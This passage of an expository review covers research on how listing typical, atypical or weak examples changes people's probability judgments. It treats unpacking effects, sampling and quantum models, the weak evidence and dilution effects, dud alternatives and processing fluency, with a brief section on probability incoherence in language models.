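The difference was significant in only 3 of the 12 individual questions. These three asked about presents for a mother, degrees in a scientific field, and family activities, which are categories with unclear boundaries. In the question about family activities, 38% of those who read similar examples made at least one error, compared with 6% of those who read diverse examples. Someone who reads a list of art exhibitions, museums and castles may reasonably doubt that a trip to a shopping mall counts.

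The researchers chose statements that resembled the diverse examples (Denmark, Scotland and Spain matched Austria, Ireland and Portugal), so the test was more likely to find errors among people who had read the similar examples. That makes the small number of affected questions more convincing. But with about 50 people in each group, the test could have missed smaller differences in the other nine questions.

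Hadjichristidis and colleagues then reanalysed Experiments 1a and 1b to see whether the three affected questions had caused the gap in estimates. The gap did not differ significantly between those three and the other nine (p = .153). Based on the averages reported for each question, the gap was about 8 percentage points in Experiment 1a and 7 in Experiment 1b for the affected questions, and about 5 and 4 points for the others. Misreading may have added to the gap, but most of the gap remained in the nine questions where the test found no significant misreading.

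The lottery question in Experiment 4 was harder to misunderstand. Participants imagined a person who had bought every ticket numbered above 50 in a lottery with tickets from 1 to 100. One group judged the probability that this person would win with "ticket number #70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets". The other group read the same question with the numbers 57, 74 and 89. Both groups judged the same 50 tickets, all equally likely to win, but the group that read the more spread-out numbers gave higher ratings (3.98 against 3.68, p = .026).

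These experiments weaken the claim that lists affect judgments only by changing what people take the question to mean. They leave open whether such a change explains why unlikely examples lower probability judgments, because they compared one list with another and matched the examples for typicality and probability. "Horses or some other types of pets" could still mislead people about the question in a way that a list of three ordinary cities does not.

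### What came to mind

If similar examples keep other possibilities out of mind, people who read them should find it harder to think of different examples. Experiment 3 tested this with two questions that had shown no significant misreading. One was about illnesses. Its similar examples were asthma, bronchitis and pneumonia, and its diverse examples were asthma, dermatitis and neurosis. The other question was about car models. The researchers preregistered the design and analyses.

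After judging the probability, participants rated how easily they could think of other examples, and they had 45 seconds to write down as many as possible.

| Measure | Similar list | Diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of thinking of examples (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.09 |
| Number of new examples written | 5.24 | 5.44 |
| Number of subcategories those examples covered | 2.76 | 2.99 |

Only the difference in subcategories was statistically significant (p = .028), and it was small. The researchers estimated that the three measures together accounted for −0.7 percentage points of the gap in probability (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 0.6), which left the whole gap unexplained. Within each question, people who named examples from more subcategories did not give noticeably higher probabilities.

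This counts against the idea that a list affects estimates by limiting what people can recall. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants were asked for examples only after giving the probability. Someone who thought only of lung diseases while estimating the probability could still have remembered skin diseases when asked for a list. The students who imagined preparing for a date provide similar evidence. Those who read about the last step listed more activities than those given no examples.

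Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest other ways diversity could matter. People may represent a category by its features, such as regions of Europe, rather than by its individual members, and then counting the members they write down would miss the difference. They may judge an event more probable when what they think of is close to something on the list. Or they may judge how well the listed examples represent the category as a group.

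The last possibility could also apply to unlikely examples. Asthma and flu are not typical natural causes of death, so a description that begins with them may seem less probable even to someone who remembers cancer and heart disease and knows that they count as natural causes. Like averaging, this would be a judgment by similarity, but people would not have to calculate an average.

### Results that separate the explanations

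The basic findings fit all three explanations. Under all three, an atypical example with strong support can also raise the estimate. If a normally rare disease is spreading and has support of 5, replacement gives (5 + 2)/(5 + 2 + 4), or 64%, and averaging gives 67%. A reader who takes the question to be about this disease and others like it could also reach 64%.

The priming result from 2001 is more informative. Studying the word "horses" beforehand did not lower estimates, which counts against any version of replacement in which thinking of a weak example is enough to keep people from thinking of better ones. The result is compatible with averaging if people average only the examples in the question. It is also compatible with changed meaning, because a memory test doesn't indicate what a later question covers.

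Tomlinson found that atypical examples had no effect in small sets, which supports replacement. If people were averaging, a weak example should lower their judgment even when they have every possibility in mind. Another experiment in the same thesis points towards averaging. It adapted a memory-research procedure in which practising the recall of some items makes related items harder to remember. The practice affected how people responded to the list, but an averaging model seemed to account better for their probability judgments. Neither explanation alone fits all of the thesis's results.

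A more direct test would add the strongest typical disease to the weak list. In the worked example, the listed diseases would then have a total support of 3 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 4. If the catch-all again kept a third of the remaining typical support, now 3, the replacement account would predict 5/9, or 56%, up from 43%. The averaging account would still predict 47%, because people already had the strongest disease in mind. The changed-meaning account, like replacement, would predict a rise, because readers who see an ordinary disease on the list would infer that ordinary diseases count. Researchers could then separate these two accounts by asking people afterwards whether a death from one of the unlisted typical diseases would count.

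## Models that treat a probability judgment as a small sample of possibilities

Replacement and averaging are rules for combining examples that someone already has in mind. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) proposed a model of how possibilities come to mind. In this model, people think of possibilities one at a time, and their probability estimate is the share that fall inside the event. Each possibility affects which one comes next, and a list of examples determines where the sequence starts. Starting from a likely example raises the estimate and starting from an unlikely one lowers it, so one process can produce both the classic and the reversed unpacking effect.

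### From a starting point to an estimate

A person in the model goes through these steps:

1. Start at an example from the question. If the question lists none, start at a possibility chosen at random, with common ones more likely to come up.
2. Think of another possibility, inside or outside the event.
3. Move to the new possibility if it is at least as probable as the current one. If it is less probable, move to it only some of the time.
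4. Count the possibility reached in step 3 as a sample, even if it is the same as the last one, and go back to step 2.
5. When time or patience runs out, report the share of samples that fell inside the event.

The chance of moving from a possibility h to a new one h′ is

min[1, w(h′) / w(h)]

where w is a possibility's weight: its probability before the evidence, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true. Only the ratio matters, so a person needs to sense that one possibility is twice as probable as another, but not how probable either is. An exact answer would require the total weight of every possibility, and there may be far too many to go through. Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, when a total is too large to compute.

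Suppose an event can happen in two ways, with weights of 8 and 1, and the only possibility outside the event has weight 4. The true probability of the event is 9/13, or 69%. Someone who starts with the likely way and then thinks of the outside possibility moves to it with probability 4/8. After two samples, this person answers 50% half the time and 100% the other half, for an average of 75%. Someone who starts with the unlikely way and then thinks of the outside possibility always moves to it, because 4 is more than 1, and answers 50%.

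A person given no examples might start from either of the two ways, with a probability proportional to its weight. The average estimate would then be 8/9 of 75% plus 1/9 of 50%, or about 72%. The likely example raises this estimate by only 3 points, while the unlikely one lowers it by 22, because people given no examples usually start from the likely way anyway.

The gap between the two starting points shrinks as the person takes more samples. The figures below are for the case where the first new possibility is the outside one and each later one is equally likely to be either of the two the person is not currently considering.

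| Samples | Average answer from the likely start | Average answer from the unlikely start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| 100 | 69.3% | 68.8% |

Both columns approach the true 69.2% because, under the rule for moving, people spend time at each possibility in proportion to its weight. For example, someone at the possibility with a weight of 8 who thinks of the one with a weight of 4 moves there half the time, but someone at the second who thinks of the first always moves. In the long run, people therefore spend twice as long at the first as at the second, wherever they started.

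In the sampling model, an unlikely example also makes people quicker to consider possibilities outside the event, whereas replacement concerns only the examples inside it. The drop in judged probability therefore depends on what comes to mind next. If the person considering the unlikely way had thought of the likely way before anything outside the event, both samples would have fallen inside the event and the answer would have been 100%.

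### A simulated diagnosis

Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated the model with invented data on eight diseases, four respiratory and four gastrointestinal. A patient can have any of the 256 possible combinations of these diseases, and each disease has its own chance of causing each symptom. The question is how likely it is that a gastrointestinal disease caused a patient's fever, nausea and fatigue. The typical list names food poisoning and stomach flu, the atypical list names gastroenteritis and stomach cancer, and both end with "any other gastrointestinal disease". When a question lists two examples, half the samples follow from each.

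Respiratory flu is one of the possibilities outside the event. In the simulation, food poisoning alone has about six times the weight of respiratory flu alone, so someone who starts at food poisoning and thinks of flu moves to it about one time in six. Stomach cancer has far less weight than flu, because it is rarer and does not cause fever, so someone who starts there and thinks of flu always moves to it.

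Compared with no list, the typical list raised the simulated estimates and the atypical list lowered them. Both differences shrank towards zero over a few thousand samples. The same mechanism reproduced two related effects, in which evidence for a weak cause lowers an estimate and implausible alternatives raise it.

The model fits Tomlinson's finding that atypical examples had no effect in small sets, since a person can soon consider every member of a small set, whatever the starting point. The priming result from 2001 is harder to reconcile with the model. Dasgupta and colleagues use it to explain anchoring, in which an irrelevant number or idea influences a later estimate. If an irrelevant idea can serve as a starting point, the word "horses" in an earlier list should have been able to serve as one too, but it did not lower the students' estimates.

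### Objects hidden in a scene

To test the model, Dasgupta and colleagues asked people to imagine that a friend had named one object, such as a table, in a scene that only the friend could see. Participants estimated the probability that the scene also contained an object starting with a certain letter. One version of the question listed typical examples, which for the table and the letter C were a chair, a computer and a curtain. Another listed atypical examples, which were a cannon, a cow and a canoe. Both lists ended with "any other object starting with a C", and a third version had no list.

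A first letter clearly defines a category. Someone who reads "a cow, a canoe or any other object starting with a C" has no good reason to doubt that a chair counts, so a narrower reading of the category is a less plausible explanation here than in questions about pets or illnesses. The examples could still suggest an outdoor scene, where computers and curtains are rare, and anyone who took them as a hint would have reason to lower the estimate.

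In Experiment 1, 59 people answered three questions of each kind, with 20 seconds per question. Typical examples raised estimates and atypical ones lowered them. Both average changes were about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the change across participants. In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in a follow-up that used six of the original 12 questions.

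| Experiment | People | With typical examples | With atypical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 20-second limit | 59 | Higher (t = 4.53) | Lower (t = −4.97) |
| 2: each list used in two scenes | 180 | No significant change | Lower (t = −3.31 and −4.31) |
| 3: 5-second limit | 62 | Higher (t = 4.76) | Lower (t = −4.82) |
| 4: remembering digits | 69 | Higher (t = 4.18) | Lower (t = −7.31) |
| Follow-up study | 84 | Higher (t = 4.03) | Lower (t = −6.44) |

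Experiment 2 tested whether the effect depends on the words themselves or on how well they fit the scene. A cabin and a crosswalk are typical near a road but atypical near a sink, and the reverse is true of a cup and a coffee maker. The same lists lowered estimates when their objects were atypical of the scene but not when they were typical. This is good evidence that the drop comes from a poor match between the examples and the scene, not from some oddity of the examples.

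The model also predicts that both effects will grow when people take fewer samples. Experiment 3 cut the time limit to 5 seconds and paid more for quicker answers, which was meant to reduce the number of samples. The rise was larger among the faster answers than among the slower ones (p < .05), but the drop was not significantly larger (p = .4). In Experiment 4, people had to remember three digits while they answered. The drop was larger than in Experiment 1 (p < .001), but the rise did not differ significantly.

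Neither comparison is a strong test. People may answer faster because a question is easier or because they are more confident. Experiments 1 and 4 also used separate groups of people, who were paid different amounts.

Dasgupta and colleagues also fitted the model to the results, using a database of labelled photographs to estimate which objects tend to appear together. The best fit was 230 samples per judgment for Experiments 1 and 2, 170 for Experiment 3 and 110 for Experiment 4. The decline matches the prediction, but the number of hidden objects in the imagined scene also fell in the fit, from 6 to 3 to 2. Because both numbers were free to change, the lower sample counts are not an independent measure of how much people thought.

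The follow-up study tested whether listing examples in one question affects the answer to the next. The second question listed no examples and covered a wider category, such as objects starting with C or R. Participants gave lower estimates for it if the first question had listed atypical examples (t = −5.08), but typical examples had no significant effect. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people reuse their earlier thinking to save effort. Some participants may instead have wanted their two answers to be consistent.

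### Why typical examples sometimes raised estimates

The rise with typical examples conflicts with the 2004 experiments, in which Sloman and colleagues found that typical examples had no effect. Dasgupta and colleagues traced the one apparent exception to a single question about guns bought at a hardware store. The question listed a staple gun as the typical example. Many people would not have counted a staple gun as a gun until they read the list, so the list may have enlarged the category.

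Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that time limits explain the conflict. In their simulations, the rise vanished after fewer samples than the drop did, so people with plenty of time, as in 2004, might show only the drop. The example with weights of 8, 1 and 4 follows the same pattern. After ten samples, starting from the likely possibility raises the answer less than 1 point above the one given without a list, while starting from the unlikely possibility still lowers it by about 5 points.

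This explanation doesn't easily account for Experiment 2, which had the same 20-second limit as Experiment 1 but showed no rise. Every experiment that showed a rise took its questions from the same set of 12. The typical lists in those questions named three objects that suit the scene well, whereas the typical lists in Experiment 2 named only two, and some of these were less obvious. For a cabinet, for example, they were toothpaste and a tray.

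The older, memory-based explanation may be enough. People do not normally sort objects by first letter, so listing three likely objects that start with C could remind them of possibilities they would have missed, much as "hung jury" does in the trial problem. Common diseases and European countries come to mind more easily, so listing typical ones adds less.

A simpler rival explanation is that people start from the low probability of the listed example and adjust upwards too little. Dasgupta and colleagues reject this because it cannot explain why typical examples raise estimates. A chair is less probable than an object starting with C, so starting from the chair should not produce too high an answer. Their argument is sound, but it relies on this rise, which is less dependable than the drop. Someone who doubts the rise can still explain the drop as insufficient adjustment.

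### Memory and noise models

Several earlier models cannot produce the drop. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) describes the memory model MINERVA-DM, in which people count the stored memories that are similar enough to the event. The count includes some irrelevant memories, which makes the estimate too high. In HyGene, another memory model, people retrieve a limited number of possibilities and judge the event from those. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a listed example can only raise the estimate in these models, because it adds a possibility inside the event and its weakness has no effect on what people think of next.

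Costello and Watts propose a simpler model, in which people follow probability theory but make random errors in recall. Each remembered episode has a marker for whether the event occurred, and people misread a marker with a small probability d. If P is the estimate they would give without errors, their average estimate is

P + d − 2dP

With d at 0.1, a probability of 90% becomes 82% and a probability of 10% becomes 18%. When people judge the n parts of an event separately, the errors add up, and the total exceeds the estimate for the whole by an average of (n − 1)d, which is 30 percentage points for four parts. This average excess can never be negative, so the model explains why separate estimates usually sum to too much but not why they sometimes sum to too little.

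When a single question includes a list, the formula predicts no change in the estimate, since P is the same for both descriptions. Longer descriptions might cause more recall errors and so raise d. But as long as d stays below one half, raising it moves estimates towards 50% and never past it. In the 2001 experiment, atypical examples moved the mean from above 50% to below it, so these extra errors cannot account for the drop.

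Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, also explain errors in probability judgment through sampling. According to *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), both this model and the noise model assume that people draw independent samples from one underlying probability for the event. If samples are independent, the first one cannot influence the rest, so listing examples should not change the average answer unless it changes the underlying probability. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, let successive samples depend on each other. Such a model could in principle produce the drop in judged probability if a listed example sets the first sample.

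### The quantum account

The only other formal account here that covers both effects uses the mathematics of quantum theory, but it doesn't assume that the brain works by quantum physics. Busemeyer and colleagues represent a person's beliefs as an arrow of length 1 in a space whose directions stand for combinations of features. Each possible answer to a question corresponds to a part of that space. To judge how probable an answer is, a person projects the arrow onto that part, roughly as a lamp casts a stick's shadow onto a floor. The judged probability is the squared length of the projection.

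A question about "death from a disease" involves one direct projection. A question that mentions pneumonia involves two, one through pneumonia and one through the other diseases, and the person adds their squared lengths. If the lengths are 0.7 and 0.1, the judged probability is 0.49 + 0.01, or 50%. When the question doesn't mention pneumonia, the two projections combine before squaring. If they point in the same direction, the judged probability is 0.8², or 64%, so mentioning pneumonia lowers the estimate. If they point in opposite directions, it is 0.6², or 36%, so mentioning pneumonia raises the estimate.

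The 14-point difference in either direction is called interference. Aerts and colleagues note that because interference can be positive or negative, quantum models can explain both unpacking effects with one mechanism. This flexibility also makes the account hard to test on lists. The mathematics does not connect the sign of the interference to how typical or probable the listed examples are, so researchers have to choose the sign to match the result. The sampling model predicts in advance that listing an example that is improbable given the evidence should lower the estimate. Experiment 2 tested this prediction, and the results were consistent with it.

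### Language models

Language models also give different probabilities to the same event when its description changes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures" by then.

When language models judge each possible outcome separately, their probabilities can sum to far more than 100%, as people's can. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) reports a system in which each model judged one outcome. For the question of which of four sectors would produce the largest stock market launch by a US AI startup in 2026, the four probabilities summed to 250%. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that OpenAI's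 GPT-5 was more coherent than people on questions involving "and", "or" and opposites, but their study did not focus on lists of examples.

Li, He and Li (2026) ran the nearest equivalent to an unpacking experiment in *Beyond Calibration*. They tested Jev, a model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with publicly available weights. Each of 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For instance, a statement might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. The researchers asked each model how likely the label was to be "not" a given one, and how likely it was to be "either" of the other two, which describes the same event.

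The correct answer, averaged over the three labels, is two thirds. Naming the two remaining labels lowered Jev's average from 67.4% to 62.4% and Qwen's from 49.8% to 43.5%. Support theory predicts a rise, so these drops are in the direction of a reversed unpacking effect. Jev's probabilities for the three labels, each elicited separately, added up to 114%.

The resemblance to the human effect is probably superficial. The lists named every remaining possibility, without a catch-all, and the questions had already defined all three labels, so the lists could not bring overlooked possibilities to mind or crowd out unlisted ones. Li and colleagues did not compare typical with atypical examples or test whether rewording a question without a list would shift the answers by a similar amount. Gemini's two answers about India and Pakistan differ by 7 points even though neither question included a list,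 and that difference is larger than the shift of 5 or 6 points in this experiment.

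## Weak causes, minor side effects and implausible rivals

Listing examples of an outcome should not change its estimated probability, but evidence for the outcome, however weak, should raise the estimate at least slightly. In *When good evidence goes bad* (2011), the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that weak evidence can lower the estimate instead, and called this the weak evidence effect. In related experiments, minor side effects made a drug seem less harmful, and implausible rivals made an outcome seem more likely.

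### Weak evidence for an outcome

A press release from Brown University (2011), where the three psychologists worked, describes one of their questions. Participants read that hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, and judged how likely it was that at least a fifth of US cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Some also read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit. Those who read about the credit gave lower estimates than those who had not, although a separate group rated the credit as evidence for the outcome. In *Perceiving Speaker’s Certainty*, Fang and Li (2025) quote another question, about whether Afghanistan would have a stable government in five years. Reading that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops lowered the estimates.

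In an experiment about a month before the 2010 US House elections, 98 people judged how likely the Republicans were to win control (Scharfenberg, *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*, 2011). Some of them first read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race. The average rating was 56.3 out of 100 with the endorsement and 64.8 without it, according to psychologist Tania Lombrozo's NHPR article *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013).

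Participants then chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $30 if the Republicans won. Those who had read about the endorsement were less likely to gamble, which suggests that they had lost some confidence in a Republican win and were not just using the rating scale differently. The gamble was still worth about $17 on average at the lower mean rating of 56.3%, and it is worth more than $10 whenever the probability of a win is above one third.

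The effect also appeared in everyday situations. People were less willing to bet that milk in a fridge would spoil by a certain date if they had read that the power had been off for 30 minutes.

Fernbach and colleagues think that people focus on the cause in the question and neglect other causes. Someone who reads about a $250 tax credit may consider only how much it would raise car sales, and forget that petrol could become expensive or batteries cheap. This account is close to the replacement explanation of the reversed unpacking effect, but replacement may be easier here because these questions have no catch-all to remind people of other causes.

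### Minor side effects

In the United States, drug advertisements have to list common side effects as well as serious ones. In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested whether mentioning minor side effects makes the serious ones seem less severe. They ran six experiments with 3,059 US participants. In the first, 804 people heard a real radio-style commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard a version that didn't mention nausea, dry mouth and constipation, and was three seconds shorter as a result.

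The table gives average ratings of severity on a seven-point scale. The last drug, Xylopinol, is fictional.

| Drug | People compared | Serious side effects only | Serious and minor side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta (depression) | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta (sleep disorder) | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify (depression) | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 |
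| Xylopinol (sleep disorder) | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Pooling these results with those of a sixth experiment gave a small but consistent gap of 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366).

Participants in these experiments rated the severity of side effects, not their probability. Averaging can be a sensible way to judge severity. If "how serious are the side effects?" means how serious they typically are, adding dry mouth to a list that includes suicidal thoughts should lower the answer. But adding minor side effects also made the drugs as a whole seem safer, which it should not do. Ratings of Abilify's overall risk fell from 5.60 to 5.23, and ratings of how safe Concerta would be to take rose from 3.14 to 3.47.

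Participants who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered more of the serious side effects than those who heard the shorter one (3.18 against 2.78 on average). The minor side effects had not made people forget the serious ones, which counts against replacement and fits averaging. The Xylopinol experiment also had a third group, who read the full list with the serious side effects in large red type. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as that of the group whose list had no minor side effects. Sivanathan and Kakkar conclude that people still average, but give the highlighted items more weight.

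The effect on how attractive people found the drugs is less certain. In most of the experiments, Sivanathan and Kakkar found no direct difference, only an indirect effect. People who saw the full list rated the side effects as less severe, and people who gave lower severity ratings tended to find the drug more attractive.

Psychologists call the general pattern the dilution effect. According to *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, many studies have found it, including studies of legal and social reasoning. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, show that it depends on how weak the added material is. In one of their four experiments, participants read an interview with a politician who supported a new railway route. The strong argument was that the route would cut the journey from an hour and a half to an hour. Adding that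 the ride would be less curvy, quieter and smoother lowered average support from 3.75 to 3.47 on a five-point scale.

An experiment about renovating a cultural centre had the opposite result. Adding a new window, better lighting and repaired tiles to an argument about energy use and air pollution raised support from 3.88 to 4.22. Participants had rated these additions 0.78 points weaker than the main argument, compared with 1.31 points for the additions in the railway experiment. Obermaier and Koch conclude that moderate arguments add to a strong one and weak arguments dilute it. They thought of this explanation after seeing the two results, but then compared weak and moderate arguments directly in an experiment about health check-ups. Participants rated their attitudes to each proposal, so this research, like the drug research, did not measure probability judgments.

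### Implausible rivals

Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, added weak possibilities to the alternatives rather than to the focal event. In their first experiment, 44 students read about surveys, including one in which children chose their favourite dinner. The students judged how likely pizza was to have been the most popular choice. Some saw hamburger as the only other option, while others also saw eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. These extra options, which the researchers call duds, raised the average rating for pizza from 9.43 to 9.96 on an 11-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". Across ten questions, the average rose from 8.55 to 9.37, a large effect (d = 1.02).

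This can be seen as a reversed unpacking effect on "not pizza". If naming two unpopular dinners makes "not pizza" seem less likely, pizza must seem more likely. The error is even clearer than in an unpacking experiment, because the duds were real additions to the survey and could only take votes from pizza or leave its chances unchanged.

But the two effects may not have the same cause. Windschitl and Chambers suggest that people compare the focal event with each rival in turn, and that easy wins against the duds make it look stronger. To test this, they asked 38 students to rate the focal options against all options of the same kind, such as how much children like pizza compared with all dinner foods. The ratings were higher when the students had just read a list that included duds (7.62 against 7.20 on a nine-point scale). If the duds only weakened the case for "not pizza", they should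 not have made pizza itself seem more popular.

Another experiment used raffles, which leave less room for interpretation because the number of tickets determines the chance of winning. Students rated how good they felt about their chances on a nine-point scale. In the raffle below, the student held 39 tickets.

| Tickets held by the other players | True chance of winning | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
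| 31 | 55.7% | 6.23 |
| 31, 2 and 3 | 52.0% | 6.81 |
| 31, 4 and 8 | 47.6% | 6.45 |

Over eight such sets of raffles, adding duds raised the average rating from 6.09 to 6.46, although it lowered the true chance of winning. Adding slightly stronger players, as in the last row, made no significant difference (5.90). This pattern is hard to explain by averaging. In the example, the average rival holds 31 tickets in the first row, 12 in the second and about 14 in the third, so people who judged their rivals by the average should have felt much more confident in both the second and third rows. Comparison with each rival, or a mixture of averaging and adding, explains the ratings more easily.

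The dud-alternative effect also depends on how people answer. When 111 students answered the survey questions, those who placed imaginary bets of up to $5 bet more with duds present ($3.77 against $3.36), but those who gave percentages hardly changed their answers (68.6% against 67.3%, p = .37). Another experiment, with 193 students, compared raffles with and without duds, which lowered the true chance of winning by about 5 percentage points on average. Students who gave percentages at their own pace lowered their answers by 3.8 points. Those who had three seconds to look at each raffle, and marked a scale without numbers, raised theirs by 4.0 points out of 100. In two more raffle experiments, Windschitl and Krizan (2005, *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*) found that time pressure and scales without numbers made people rely more on comparisons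 with individual rivals.

Other researchers have since found the dud-alternative effect in police line-ups and memory tests, but it is weak evidence about how a list will change someone's percentage estimate. The reversed unpacking effect did appear in percentage estimates, including those for the girl who might hate horses, so people can make that error even when the question encourages them to calculate.

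### What a weak example suggests about the evidence left out

A lower estimate can be reasonable when the person offering weak evidence would have offered stronger evidence if it existed. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn made this argument about faint praise in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013). As NHPR explains, a reference that praises only a job applicant's taste in ties suggests that the applicant has no more relevant strengths, if the referee would know about such strengths and have reason to mention them.

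Suppose half of all applicants are good. Among good applicants, 90% are punctual and 80% have done excellent work. Among poor applicants, 60% are punctual and 20% have done excellent work. Within each group, punctuality and excellent work are unrelated. An employer who learns from an attendance record that an applicant is punctual should raise the probability that the applicant is good from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

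Now suppose the employer hears about the applicant's punctuality from a referee who always mentions excellent work if there is any, and mentions punctuality only if there is no excellent work. A good applicant gets this report with probability 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, and a poor one with probability 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The probability that the applicant is good is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. Punctuality still counts in the applicant's favour, but the lack of praise for excellent work counts more heavily against them. If the referee knew nothing about the applicant's work, the probability would again be 60%.

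Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested the argument with a game in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One wants to convince a judge that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other that they average less. Each may show the judge one stick. If the first contestant would always show the longest stick and shows one of 6 inches, the other four must be shorter. If all lengths were equally common, those four would average 3.5 inches, and all five would average only 4 inches.

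The 723 participants first said which stick each contestant would show, then judged a new set of sticks from one example. An answer of 50 out of 100 meant they thought both verdicts equally likely. When the example was weak, such as a 6-inch stick from the first contestant, people who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence averaged 34.7, so the evidence backfired. Those with other expectations averaged 50.1. The faint-praise argument predicts this result, but Barnett and colleagues did not control what people expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

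Weak evidence can lower a rational observer's belief even when its source isn't trying to persuade anyone. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows this mathematically for a case where the only bias is in which results researchers report.

### Where this argument applies

In comments on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about the research by Fernbach and colleagues, several readers objected that people usually give the best evidence they have. This could explain some of the lower estimates for electric cars, and a $250 tax credit may also suggest that Congress has little interest in doing more. However, according to the paper's abstract, which the post reproduces, the second experiment ruled out the readers' explanation. It also fits the fridge question poorly. Learning that the power was off for only 30 minutes rules out a longer power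 cut, but few people would have expected one, so this should hardly lower the estimate.

The argument differs slightly for drug advertisements. A list that mentions dry mouth has probably already covered everything worse, whereas a list of only serious side effects may leave readers wondering what else there is. Readers could therefore reasonably find the longer list reassuring. Large red type should not have removed that reassurance, since the list still included the minor side effects, but the ratings were as high as if the reassurance had been removed. The type may itself have suggested danger, so this result doesn't settle the matter.

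The argument cannot explain the raffle results, because the students could see every player's tickets. It also cannot explain the lower ratings for closely spaced ticket numbers in the lottery question, because every ticket was equally likely to win and so no better examples were available. It is also a poor explanation for the results with hidden objects. Only the imaginary friend could see the scene, so a question that mentioned a cow and a canoe gave no reason to think the scene contained no chair.

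Questions about causes of death fall in between. A reader who sees asthma and flu on a list might wonder why cancer is missing, but would not conclude that cancer is rare, because people already know it is common. Unlike the changed-meaning explanation, this argument assumes that readers understand the question correctly and treat the choice of examples as evidence about the answer.

That evidence is stronger when readers rely on the author to know what could happen. If an engineer asked how a dam might fail mentions only a plane crash and a meteorite, the listener has good reason to think the engineer knows of no likelier cause. The two examples would be much weaker evidence of this if the engineer had chosen them to show how varied the causes could be.

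## Long and complicated lists

Ordinary examples can also lower an estimate if they make a description harder to take in. In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011, *Unpacking Unpacking*) found that describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They conclude that extra detail makes an event seem more complicated, and that people treat the resulting difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

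Processing fluency is the ease with which people take something in. It depends partly on how complex and how coherent a message is (Schwarz and colleagues, 2021). A list could therefore be hard to process because it is long or because its items are barely related. People might connect difficulty with low probability because common events are familiar, and familiar things are usually easy to process.

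### Reminders against difficulty

Unpacking "rain next week" into "rain on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday or Sunday" makes the description longer without bringing any new possibility to mind, because people already know the days of the week. In the trial problem, by contrast, "a hung jury" added only a few words and named an outcome that many people had probably overlooked.

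Redden and Frederick describe difficulty as working against the reminders that a list provides. As a hypothetical example, suppose the focal event has support of 6 and the alternative has support of 4, so the estimate without a list is 60%. A list adds support by reminding people of possibilities they had missed, but its harder wording reduces the total by 10%.

| Support added by reminders | Support after the 10% loss | Judged probability |
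|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 57% |
| 0.67 | 6.0 | 60% |
| 2 | 7.2 | 64% |

With these numbers, the list raises the estimate only if the overlooked possibilities add more than a ninth to the support people already had in mind. Listing the weekdays adds less than that, but mentioning a hung jury may add more. This would explain why Redden and Frederick found that estimates fell mainly when the details were already easy to think of. Support theory cannot produce the result in the first row.

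Lists of typical examples made no difference to estimates in the 2001 and 2004 experiments, and they raised estimates in most of the experiments with hidden objects. If difficulty always mattered, these lists should have lowered estimates too. But they usually named only one to three examples before the catch-all, so they may have been too short to be difficult.

Even a long list can raise an estimate if its contents are new to the reader. In an experiment in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022), all participants read that every person had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a newly discovered infection. One group read that the siphonaptera flea transmitted it. Another read about seven kinds of flea, including siphonaptera and culex, without a separate probability for each. Participants then rated how likely people were to get the infection, from "Not likely at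 all" to "Extremely likely". Naming seven kinds of flea made the infection seem more likely than naming one.

Few participants could have thought of these fleas on their own, unlike the days of the week. The names were strange, but each flea had its own short sentence with the same wording, which may have kept the list easy to read. Unlike in a standard unpacking experiment, the shorter version named one flea rather than none, and everyone knew the total probability, so the extra fleas could not reasonably have raised it.

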